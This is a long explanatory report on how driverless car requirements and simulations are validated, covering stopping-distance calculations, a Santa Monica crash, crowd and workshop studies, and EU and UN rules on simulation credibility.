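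The organisers play a simulated drive at 30 mph in which a child steps out between two vans, 12 metres ahead. The car meets both requirements, but it travels 6.7 metres before the brakes come on and hits the child at about 23 mph. The organisers then play the same scene at 20 mph. The car travels 4.5 metres before braking and 5.7 metres while braking, so it stops about 2 metres short of the child.

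Everyone should see the drawback and the benefit together. The last column below is based on the car keeping a steady speed past a kilometre of parked vans.

| Speed | Child steps out 12 m ahead | Child steps out 6 m ahead | Extra time per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | Hit at 23 mph | Hit at 30 mph | None |
| 20 mph | Car stops in time | Hit at 17 mph | 37 seconds |
| 15 mph | Car stops in time | Hit at 6 mph | 75 seconds |

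Hawkins and colleagues want stakeholders to give independent views, so each person should write down a choice and a reason before the discussion starts. A parent might choose 15 mph because children on this street play between the vans. A passenger might accept an extra 37 seconds per kilometre but not 75. The operator might worry that drivers behind a car doing 15 mph will overtake dangerously. The organisers should record the reasons as well as the choices, because watching the street or running a trial could show whether the parent and the operator are right.

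Suppose the group agrees that the car should be able to stop for the child at 12 metres. The obvious rewrite is a 20 mph limit beside parked vans, but it would fail in the rain. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 12.5 metres to stop from 20 mph, and would hit the child at about 5 mph. A better version is: "While passing parked vehicles that could hide a person, the car shall travel slowly enough to stop within 12 metres." In symbols,

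$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 12$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, $\rho$ the response time in seconds and $b$ the braking the road allows. This permits about 22 mph in the dry and just under 20 in the wet.

The organisers should then run the new rule and let people look for cases where it fails. Somebody will probably ask what happens if a child steps out 6 metres ahead, and even a car doing 20 mph would hit that child at 17 mph. The rule therefore depends on an assumption about where children step out, and the group must either accept the remaining risk or base the rule on a shorter distance. To stop within 6 metres on a dry road, the car would have to slow to 14 mph.

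### A similar case in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a street in Santa Monica, California, away from any junction. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

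Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that in Waymo's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is good evidence that the car reacted well once the child came into view. But the federal regulator, NHTSA, is also investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution" before that, given how close it was to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA expects to examine how the software is intended to behave in and around school zones, which is a question about the specification.

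The crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, according to the NTSB findings quoted by the Santa Monica Lookout. By a rough calculation, the car would have stopped if it had still been doing 15 mph and had braked just as hard over the same distance. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car from just under 16 mph.

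That doesn't make 17 mph careless, since the car was well below the limit and it is easy to pick the right speed after a crash. But before release, Waymo could have shown parents this kind of street and asked how far beyond a school zone the lower speed should continue when parked cars block the view.

### Asking a crowd to compare drives

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of this general idea in the research covered here. Most of the researchers worked at the driverless car company Motional. They tested whether the ranking of drives produced by an expert-written rulebook of 14 driving rules matched people's preferences.

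The researchers built 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Many of the drives were deliberately poor, so that people would have to choose between different faults, and none came from a program obeying the rulebook. Sixty-five people recruited online watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and chose the more reasonable one. Together they compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 answers.

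Agreement varied widely between pairs. In 763 pairs (45%), more than nine in ten viewers chose the same drive. In 180 pairs (11%), the more popular drive got no more than 60% of the votes. No rulebook could satisfy everyone on those 180 pairs, and a developer who showed one of them to only a handful of people could find a majority for either drive.

Helou and colleagues used all the votes to score every drive, and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right choice. The median participant agreed with these choices 84.1% of the time. The rulebook matched them on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank, which is respectable for rules that experts wrote without seeing the votes.

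The disagreements are more useful to a developer than the overall score. Even in the pairs where viewers were nearly unanimous, the rulebook, with a small statistical model to decide the pairs it left unranked, made the opposite choice about 13% of the time. That is roughly 100 pairs. By looking at individual cases, Helou and colleagues found several probable faults in the rules:

- The rule on keeping clear of pedestrians on the pavement seemed too strict. All 14 viewers of one pair rejected a drive that changed lanes to satisfy it.
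- The rule on keeping clear of pedestrians in the road gave too little weight to speed. In one pair, 33 of 34 viewers preferred a slow drive to a much faster one that the rule had scored as better.
- No rule required the car to give way to people on a crosswalk.
- The ranking was too rigid. All 14 viewers of another pair preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle, although the rulebook ranked staying on the correct side higher.

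This is almost an example of a demonstration changing a requirement, but Helou and colleagues report results only for the original rulebook. Those results don't show whether viewers would have preferred the drives that a corrected version ranked higher.

The choice of viewers is a serious weakness. Every viewer had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, which makes sense for judging driving but excludes people who encounter cars only as pedestrians. In the British workshops, non-drivers in Leicester had a much lower opinion of ordinary driving than drivers did, so experienced drivers may well accept behaviour that pedestrians would not. The scenarios were also limited to sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car.

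Helou and colleagues warn that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation, and that the study's videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. In one pair of videos, the car hit a vehicle in one and a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, in the other. Five of the 34 viewers chose the drive that hit the person. They may have meant to, or they may have misread the video. Two of the statistical models trained on the votes also ranked that drive higher, but the rulebook did not.

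Developers should therefore treat a surprising vote as a reason to review a rule, not to change it automatically. Asking people to comment after each choice, as in the parked-van session, would help explain their votes, and Helou and colleagues recommend it.

### Headsets and a sense of control

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to existing driving software in two widely used simulators. Fifty participants watched drives on a screen and through a virtual reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat, and rated the drives' safety from 1 to 5.

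The headset made no significant difference to the ratings. A study of 50 people could miss a small effect, but organisers with little money can probably use an ordinary screen. The study did not include the view of a pedestrian in the car's path, where a headset might matter more.

People felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, even though the car still steered itself and sometimes crashed. The drives with speed control came after the others, so the difference may partly reflect people getting used to the simulator. Still, letting viewers adjust the speed may itself make the car seem safer. Viewers should use the controls to explore the rule, then give their verdict on a run they can't influence, since robotaxi passengers won't be able to control the speed.

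The study also gives a good reason to involve people. Researchers often count a simulated test as passed if the car stays in its lane. Birchler and colleagues show a car that passes by this measure even though it drives through a red light, which anyone watching would have objected to.

### What evidence people trust

A demonstration may help people judge a requirement without persuading them that the car is safe. After the British workshops on the "careful and competent" standard, the Department for Transport's researchers asked the 84 participants which single kind of evidence they would most trust to show that an automated vehicle is safe.

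| Evidence | People |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audits | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as injury figures | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare scenarios, such as simulation or video | 8 |
| Clear explanation of how the system works | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

A separate survey of 651 people, reported in Houghton's *What makes a self-driving vehicle feel safe?*, suggests a similar interest in outside checks. In that survey, 49.8% thought an annual software check would increase trust, and 48.4% thought the same of independent software audits.

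In the discussions, drivers in both Leicester and Norfolk called video of complex situations essential, and people in Leicester said that "seeing is believing". The survey's figure of 8 is consistent with this interest in simulation, because respondents could give only one answer, and someone who most trusts a certificate may still want to see what the certifier saw. Rural non-drivers wanted videos from several sources besides the company, and some preferred live events. Participants from the Norfolk villages also wanted evidence from around Norwich, where they would encounter the cars.

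These wishes are compatible if an independent body chooses the scenarios, runs the simulation on local roads and publishes the results. The company would still supply the requirements and answer technical questions.

### How a demonstration can mislead

A company can easily choose scenarios that its car handles well. The Department for Transport's researchers come close to recommending this when they suggest finding the "most persuasive" examples of careful and competent behaviour. That may work for advertising, but in a validation session it would hide the faults that people came to find. The organisers should draw scenarios at random from the full list and let outsiders add more. D-RISK, a British research project, collected unusual situations from traffic cameras, accident reports and the public. *Is it possible to shift public opinion on automated cars?*, by D-RISK partner DG Cities,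 describes a later project in which emergency services helped to gather and check such cases. A fire crew will think of hazards that a software team would miss, such as a hose across the road.

The camera angle can also make the car look safer. Seen from above, a car that stops 1.8 metres from a child seems to have plenty of room, but from the child's height the bonnet fills the view. Organisers should show every run from all the views, starting with that of the person most at risk. Polished graphics can have a similar effect. When Birchler and colleagues asked what made the simulators realistic or unrealistic, participants commented on the look of objects 46 times and on the traffic rules only 10 times. Plain shapes with speeds and distances on the screen keep attention on the car's behaviour, though they may look amateurish.

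Hindsight has the opposite effect and makes people more likely to blame the car. Once viewers have seen the child step out, 30 mph looks reckless. This may partly explain why the workshop participants so rarely excused drivers. To prevent hindsight from affecting their answers, viewers could watch the approach to the vans and write down how fast the car should go before they see what happens. In most runs nothing should happen, as on a real street. Viewers can still change their minds afterwards, but their first answers will be on record.

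People can also easily mistake a smooth ride for a safe one. Cities Today reports on public trials in Greenwich, London, where cars drove a five-mile route with two members of the trial team on board. After the trials, 83.6% of participants agreed that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones, up from 68.3% before. DG Cities' *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?* reports that the share who considered the vehicles trustworthy rose from 71.3% to 87.2% after a trial.

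A five-mile drive gives people almost no evidence about the risk of injury. At the American injury rate used earlier, the chance of an injury on a drive that long is about 1 in 260,000. In a car a hundred times as dangerous, it would be about 1 in 2,600, so nearly everyone would still have a pleasant trip. Organisers can ask participants about comfort and safety separately, and show them a pair of drives in which the more comfortable one is more dangerous. The parked vans example can supply this pair, because until a child appears, the ride at a steady 30 mph feels no worse than the ride that slows down, and it is quicker.

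Even a fair demonstration of a rare event can mislead if viewers don't know how rare it is. Suppose that on streets like this one a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car once in every 100,000 kilometres of driving. Slowing to 20 mph adds 37 seconds per kilometre, or about 1,000 hours of travel time for each collision it prevents, and many people would accept that. If it happens once in 10 million kilometres, the added time is about 100,000 hours per collision prevented, and reasonable people might disagree about whether to slow down, even though the video is the same. Organisers should therefore put the best estimate of the frequency next to each scenario, such as "once every three months for this fleet", and give a range if the estimate is poor. If people would choose differently at either end of that range, organisers should find a better estimate before they fix the requirement, or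 start with the slower speed while they collect one.

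## Judging whether a simulation can be believed

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on the claim it is used to support. The simulated street with parked vans was enough to show residents what a speed rule does, but it couldn't predict how many children a fleet would injure on such streets. To predict that, a company would also need to know how often its cameras fail to detect a child, how drivers behind react to sudden braking, and how often children step into the road.

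### What has to be right

In the parked-van example, the car travelling at 20 mph stopped about 2 metres short of the child, assuming it braked at 7 metres per second squared. If it actually brakes at only 6, it still stops with 0.9 metres to spare. At 5, it hits the child. The simulator's answer is therefore still right if real braking is 14% weaker than assumed, but not if it is 29% weaker.

The simple program was also given the child's position as soon as the child came into view. Real software may need several camera images before it recognises a person. If that takes another 0.2 seconds, the car stops only 3 centimetres short, even with perfect brakes.

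Errors in how a simulation models other road users can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. If simulated drivers always brake in time, the car being tested will never be hit from behind, however abruptly it stops. If they only repeat what real drivers did in a recording, they may run into the test car when it brakes earlier than the recorded car did. How often each situation occurs doesn't affect any single run, but the total number of crashes depends on it.

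| Claim | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|
| The rule makes the car slow down beside parked vans | The rule and the layout of the street |
| A car that follows the rule stops for a child 12 metres ahead | Also braking, grip and response time |
| This software stops for the child | Also what the sensors receive and how the software interprets it |
| Drivers behind won't run into the car | Also how people react |
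| The fleet will injure fewer than one child a year | Also how often each situation occurs |

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, allows simulators in its virtual crash-avoidance tests to assume perfect perception and simplify the car's dynamics. The virtual sensors must still have the same position, field of view and range as the real ones. These simplifications are reasonable for testing how a car responds once it knows where an obstacle is, but a simulation that assumes perfect perception cannot show whether the camera will detect a pedestrian in heavy rain.

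Comparing two versions of the same software usually requires a less accurate simulator than predicting a crash rate does. If the simulator makes both versions brake 5% too well, the better one will probably still come out ahead. The comparison fails if the error favours one version. For instance, simulating perfect perception would make a version look safer than it is if it was designed to drive faster on the assumption that it detects everything.

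### How often each scenario occurs

Suppose a simulator finds collisions in 2% of severe cut-ins and 0.01% of ordinary ones. If a share $p$ of all cut-ins are severe, the overall collision rate is

$$0.02\,p + 0.0001\,(1-p)$$

| Share of cut-ins that are severe | Overall collision rate | Share of collisions that come from severe cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0102% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0120% | 17% |
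| 1 in 100 | 0.0299% | 67% |

The car and the simulator are the same in every row, so changing the assumed frequency of severe cut-ins is enough to nearly triple the collision rate. The assumed frequency also determines which of the simulator's errors matter. If the true collision rate in severe cut-ins is 4% instead of 2%, the overall rate rises only to 0.0104% in the top row, but to 0.05% in the bottom row. A company therefore can't know how accurately it has to simulate severe cut-ins until it knows roughly how common they are.

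Developers run dangerous scenarios much more often than they occur in traffic, because most ordinary driving is uneventful. With 10,000 runs of each kind, this simulator would produce about 201 collisions, or 1% of all runs. That percentage reflects the developers' choice of scenarios, and it can't be used as a collision rate on the road until somebody reweights the scenarios by how often they occur in traffic. Only one of the 201 collisions would come from an ordinary cut-in. That is far too few to estimate the collision rate for ordinary cut-ins, which accounts for 98% of the answer in the top row. Estimating that rate to within about 20% would take around 100 such collisions, which would require about a million runs.

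Recordings of real traffic can supply the frequencies, which don't always have to be very precise. If a company has recorded 10,000 cut-ins and one was severe, the true share of severe cut-ins could be from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Even at the upper end, the overall collision rate would be only 0.011%.

Mistakes over definitions are easier to make. Suppose an analyst counts every cut-in with a time to collision below 5 seconds as severe and finds that 1 in 100 qualifies, but the 2% collision rate came from simulated cut-ins with times below 2 seconds. Multiplying the 1-in-100 frequency by the 2% collision rate would give the alarming figure in the bottom row, which would be wrong because the two numbers refer to different events.

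The frequencies also depend on the car. Recordings of human drivers show how often people cut in front of other human drivers. An automated car that leaves longer gaps may attract more cut-ins, though milder ones, so the company should measure the frequencies again as soon as it has its own cars on the road.

### What regulators require

The United Nations' New Assessment/Test Method combines simulation with track tests, drives on real roads, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. The physical tests show whether the simulation resembles the real car.

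The European Union put detailed rules for judging simulations into law in 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its third annex, in the original text on EUR-Lex, covers the "credibility" of simulations, meaning whether they are fit for the use the manufacturer makes of them. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) would have turned the UN's guidelines on virtual testing into formal provisions. Under the UN regulation adopted in June 2026, UN News reported, manufacturers' test environments, including virtual testing tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. It makes sense to apply such criteria to physical tests too, since a foam pedestrian on an empty track is also a model of a real situation.

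Neither set of rules fixes how accurate a simulator must be. Elliot London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the UN draft requires a simulation's quality to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, so he has an interest in companies buying the most accurate kind. But the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, also considers it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator. The manufacturer therefore proposes a tolerance and must justify it, and the assessor decides whether the justification is sound.

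#### Purpose and limits

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must state what the simulation is for. Guidance from the JRC offers four levels:

1. The simulation helps engineers develop the system and doesn't count towards approval.
2. It helps them choose which physical tests to run.
3. It replaces some physical tests.
4. It replaces all of them.

An assessor can check this by tracing how the safety case uses each simulated result. If the manufacturer says the simulator is for choosing physical tests, but simulation is the only evidence for a claim about night driving, then the manufacturer is also using the simulator as evidence of safety, and nobody has shown that it is reliable enough for that.

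To check the limits, the assessor can compare the conditions in which the manufacturer checked the simulator against physical tests with those in which it used the simulator. If all the physical tests were on dry roads at 10 to 40 km/h, simulated results at 30 km/h in the dry are fairly well supported, but results at 50 km/h in the rain are an extrapolation. To rely on the latter, the manufacturer needs either more physical tests or a good physical reason to think that the model still holds.

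Under the EU regulation, manufacturers should choose enough comparison scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of scenarios can guarantee that. The JRC's guidance is more realistic. Under it, comparisons support a simulator only within limits, which manufacturers should state. A proposed amendment to the UN rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), likewise required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

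#### Comparison with physical tests

The manufacturer runs some scenarios both in simulation and with the real car, then measures how far apart the results are. The JRC wants these scenarios to differ from the ones used to tune the simulator, because engineers can adjust a bad model until it reproduces a handful of known results.

The choice of measure matters a lot. The JRC's guidance includes correlation, where a value close to 1 suggests good agreement. But if the simulated car always brakes exactly twice as hard as the real one, the correlation is a perfect 1. Another measure in the same guidance, the Sprague–Geers metric, separates errors of size from errors of timing. Its size error is

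$$d_M = \sqrt{\frac{\sum y_{\text{sim}}^2}{\sum y_{\text{real}}^2}} - 1$$

where $y$ is the quantity compared, here the braking at each moment. For the car that brakes twice as hard, $d_M$ is 1, an error of 100%. An average can also hide a brief but important error, so the assessor should look at the largest difference as well, especially just before a possible collision.

The guidance also suggests statistical tests, which assume that the simulator is accurate and look for evidence against it. With few physical tests, there will seldom be enough evidence. Suppose the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 9 metres, and three runs on a track give 10, 12 and 14 metres. The usual test statistic is

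$$t = \frac{(12 - 9)\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 2.6$$

where 12 is the average of the three runs and 2 is their standard deviation. With three runs, $t$ would have to exceed 4.3 to reject the simulator at the usual 5% level, so the simulator passes, although it is 3 metres too optimistic on average. With 30 runs and the same average and spread, $t$ would be 8.2 and the simulator would clearly fail. A manufacturer could therefore improve its chances by testing less.

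An assessor can avoid this by asking how large the error might be. Three runs are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 7 to 17 metres, so the simulator could be as much as 8 metres too optimistic. If the agreed tolerance is 1 metre, the manufacturer hasn't shown that the simulator meets it and has to do more runs.

#### Uncertainty

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and then work out how uncertain the results are. The usual method is to run the same scenario many times with values drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

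Suppose the car's braking in the parked-van scene at 20 mph could be anything from 5 to 7 metres per second squared, with every value equally likely. In a single run with the middle value of 6, the car stops safely. Over many runs with values drawn from this range, the car hits the child whenever the braking is below about 5.3, which happens about 15% of the time.

The meaning of the 15% depends on where the range came from. If the road's grip really varies that much from day to day, the car would hit about 15% of children who stepped out at that distance. If the grip is constant but nobody has measured it, the car will either stop every time or hit the child every time, and the sensible response is to measure it. The regulation requires manufacturers to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty and to add a safety margin where the remaining uncertainty is large, which here could mean driving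 past the vans at 18 mph.

#### What an assessor can do

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. An assessor could pick a few results at random and ask the manufacturer to reproduce them. The approval authority must assess the documents and may run its own physical tests, but it may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's competence.

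Physical tests are a stronger check than a handbook, because a manufacturer can write a good one about a poor simulator. The assessor should choose the tests after the manufacturer has submitted its predictions. Under a UN proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor's confirmatory tests may be virtual, provided they are within the simulator's capabilities. Virtual tests can reveal scenarios that the manufacturer avoided, but if they run in the manufacturer's own simulator, they will repeat that simulator's mistakes.

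The UN regulation is built around a safety case and a safety management system, and also requires credible testing and continuous monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation's details are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs lists guidance on applying it, dated 13 November 2026, and an October paper from the European Commission on how the next phase should address credibility and testing.

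### A golf cart in two simulations

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers' tests of an automated golf cart in two artificial environments. The cart used a stereo camera, a laser sensor (lidar) and a neural network that recognises objects. One environment was entirely virtual. In the other, the real cart drove on rollers in a laboratory, facing panels printed with pictures of people and cars.

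The virtual tests had timing problems. The simulated lidar was so slow that the engineers used only the part of its view within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, the simulator ran only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and the delay accumulated. The timing also varied from run to run, so the tests weren't repeatable. If the cart behaved differently after a software change, the engineers couldn't assume the change was the cause.

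The laboratory revealed three problems that hadn't appeared in the virtual tests:

- The neural network often failed to recognise the printed car. The panel had a lot of white space around the picture, and the network frequently classified it as a bed.
- The lidar was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or misjudged the distance.
- After a single instruction to brake, the cart always came to a complete stop, even if the instruction was a mistake.

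The braking fault is the most relevant here because it was in the specification. Measured distances jumped from one image to the next, so a stationary object at a safe distance sometimes registered as too close, and the cart stopped unnecessarily. The proposed fix was to require several brake signals in a row before the cart brakes. That would also delay braking in a real emergency, so the developers would have to check the new requirement against the hazardous scenarios again.

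Bloomfield and colleagues also recognised that the laboratory differed from the road. A real car is not surrounded by white cardboard, so the confusion with a bed may be a poor guide to how the cart would perform in traffic. The room was also small, so the engineers scaled down the distances, and the camera's distance measurements were much less consistent close up. The study shows that different test environments can reveal different faults, but not how far either environment was from reality, because it did not include the same tests on a track or road.

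*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes a method for measuring how well virtual test results represent real ones. The researchers checked the method with physical tests at Transport Canada's test centre. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022) recreated the conditions of real test drives in simulation and scored how similarly the real and virtual cars behaved. The verdict from either method applies to particular scenarios. An overall score could hide the fact that a simulator represents motorway driving well but junctions badly.

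### Simulated sensors

The JRC's guidance divides simulated sensors into three broad groups. The simplest gives the driving software a list of the objects around the car, and may leave out those hidden from view. A more detailed kind adds missed objects, false alarms and the effects of weather, based on estimated probabilities. The most detailed kind calculates how light or radar waves travel through the scene, and produces images or laser measurements for the software to interpret. The JRC wants manufacturers to use the most detailed models when perception is critical to a test.

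Engineers can check a simulated camera by comparing its images with real ones, but a difference too small for a person to notice may change what the software detects. They can also run the software on both sets of images and compare what it detects. One measure divides the area where the two detected outlines overlap by the total area they cover. If the software detects a pedestrian as a box 1 metre wide in both images, but 25 centimetres further left in one of them, the score is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. Engineers also have to count the pedestrians that the software detects in only one of the two images, because this score doesn't include them.

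London reports that rFpro has checked its lighting, fog and cloud against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experiments. Agreement with theory shows that the programmers implemented the physics correctly. Only experiments can show whether the theory left out something important, such as dirt on the lens. London also accepts that simulators are very hard to compare directly, because their accuracy depends on how people set them up. An industry group that includes rFpro is working on common measures.

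### Learned traffic and generated worlds

Developers increasingly train models on recorded traffic instead of writing rules for how simulated road users behave. Since 2023, Waymo has run a public competition for such models. Each model receives about a second of recorded traffic and produces 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. It scores well if what the real road users did looks likely given those versions. The score covers things such as their speeds, their distances from one another and whether they stayed on the road.

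Using many versions is sensible, because a driver who slowed down might just as easily have changed lanes. But most recorded traffic is uneventful, so a model could do well overall and still rarely produce a driver who swerves across two lanes. A company that relies on the model to estimate crash rates should check separately that it produces severe cut-ins about as often as they occur in real traffic.

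In February 2026 Waymo introduced a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates whole driving scenes with matching camera and lidar data. Waymo has used it to create situations its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

Generating rare scenes is a good way to look for faults. If the car drives towards a simulated tornado, engineers can judge whether the scene is realistic and fix the software. A success is harder to interpret, because there may be no real recording to compare the scene with. A generated elephant could look convincing to a person even if its lidar reflections were wrong.

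The JRC's guidance, which predates this model, gives the lowest grade to simulators that only fit data without modelling the underlying physics, because they are reliable only within the range of that data. By that standard, generated worlds are least reliable in the rare situations where developers most want to use them. The grade may be too harsh for a model trained on a very wide variety of video, but a developer would have to demonstrate this. One test would be to leave all recordings of a condition such as flooded roads out of the training data, generate flooded roads, and compare the car's behaviour there with its behaviour in the real recordings.

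Randomly generated scenes also have to be reproducible. The EU regulation requires that developers be able to rerun a random model and get exactly the same result. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a software update had fixed a fault or the scene had just been easier the next time.

### When the simulator shares the requirements' mistakes

A simulator may contain the same false assumptions as the requirements it is supposed to test. In the example about grip, the requirements depended on the road always allowing braking of at least 8 metres per second squared. If the same team builds a simulator in which every road has that much grip, the car will stop in time in every run. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the simulation shows that the goal follows from the specification and the assumed facts about the world, but no number of runs can show that those facts are true.

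This is a serious objection, because the people who write the requirements are often the natural choice to build the simulator, and agreement between the simulator and the requirements then looks like confirmation. In simulation, a single false reading never made the golf cart stop needlessly, but this problem became obvious once the engineers used a real camera.

Developers can get scenarios from people who had no part in writing the requirements, such as insurers, accident investigators and other manufacturers. In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario information, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But an outside scenario helps only if the simulator can represent what makes it dangerous. For example, if someone suggests an icy bridge, the programmers may add one that looks icy but has the grip of dry asphalt.

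Replaying recorded events tests a simulator against facts that nobody chose to include. Developers can start the simulator from the first second of a real near-crash, give it the real car's steering and braking, and check whether it predicts what happened next. If the real car slid for 40 metres and the simulated one stops in 25, the simulator is wrong. Developers should include events from other companies and from human drivers, because a company's own recordings leave out the places it has avoided.

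Physical tests are most informative when testers choose them to try to prove the simulator wrong. A test on a dry, empty track will probably agree with the simulation even if the simulation is poor. Testers could instead look for conditions where a small change in one assumption would turn a safe result into a crash, or where two simulators built by different teams disagree. In the parked-van example, that would mean wet roads and worn tyres. Developers should write down their prediction and the acceptable error before the test, so they can't explain away a bad result afterwards.

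None of this will expose every shared mistake, so the comparison has to continue after release. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report each year and show that safety performance is consistent with what was assessed before release. They have to report serious collisions without delay and some other problems within a month, including new scenarios that revealed a significant safety issue. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reported that a March 2026 amendment removed the limits on how many vehicles with automated valet parking could be approved. A mistake in one simulator could now affect a whole production line, which makes the comparison after release more important.

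Crashes are too rare to test a simulator quickly, but a simulator also predicts events that happen more often, such as emergency stops. Suppose it predicts 20 emergency stops per 100,000 kilometres, and the fleet makes 45 in that distance. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so the simulator must be wrong about the traffic, the sensors or the car, even if nobody has been hurt. The developers should then find out which part is wrong and withdraw any claim in the safety case that depended on that part.

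They also need to choose events that are related to crashes. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, used American data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If someone picked a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, comparing their distances to the vehicle ahead would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), against 50% by chance. That is good enough to compare a fleet with its simulation, but most of the short gaps flagged would be harmless because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.
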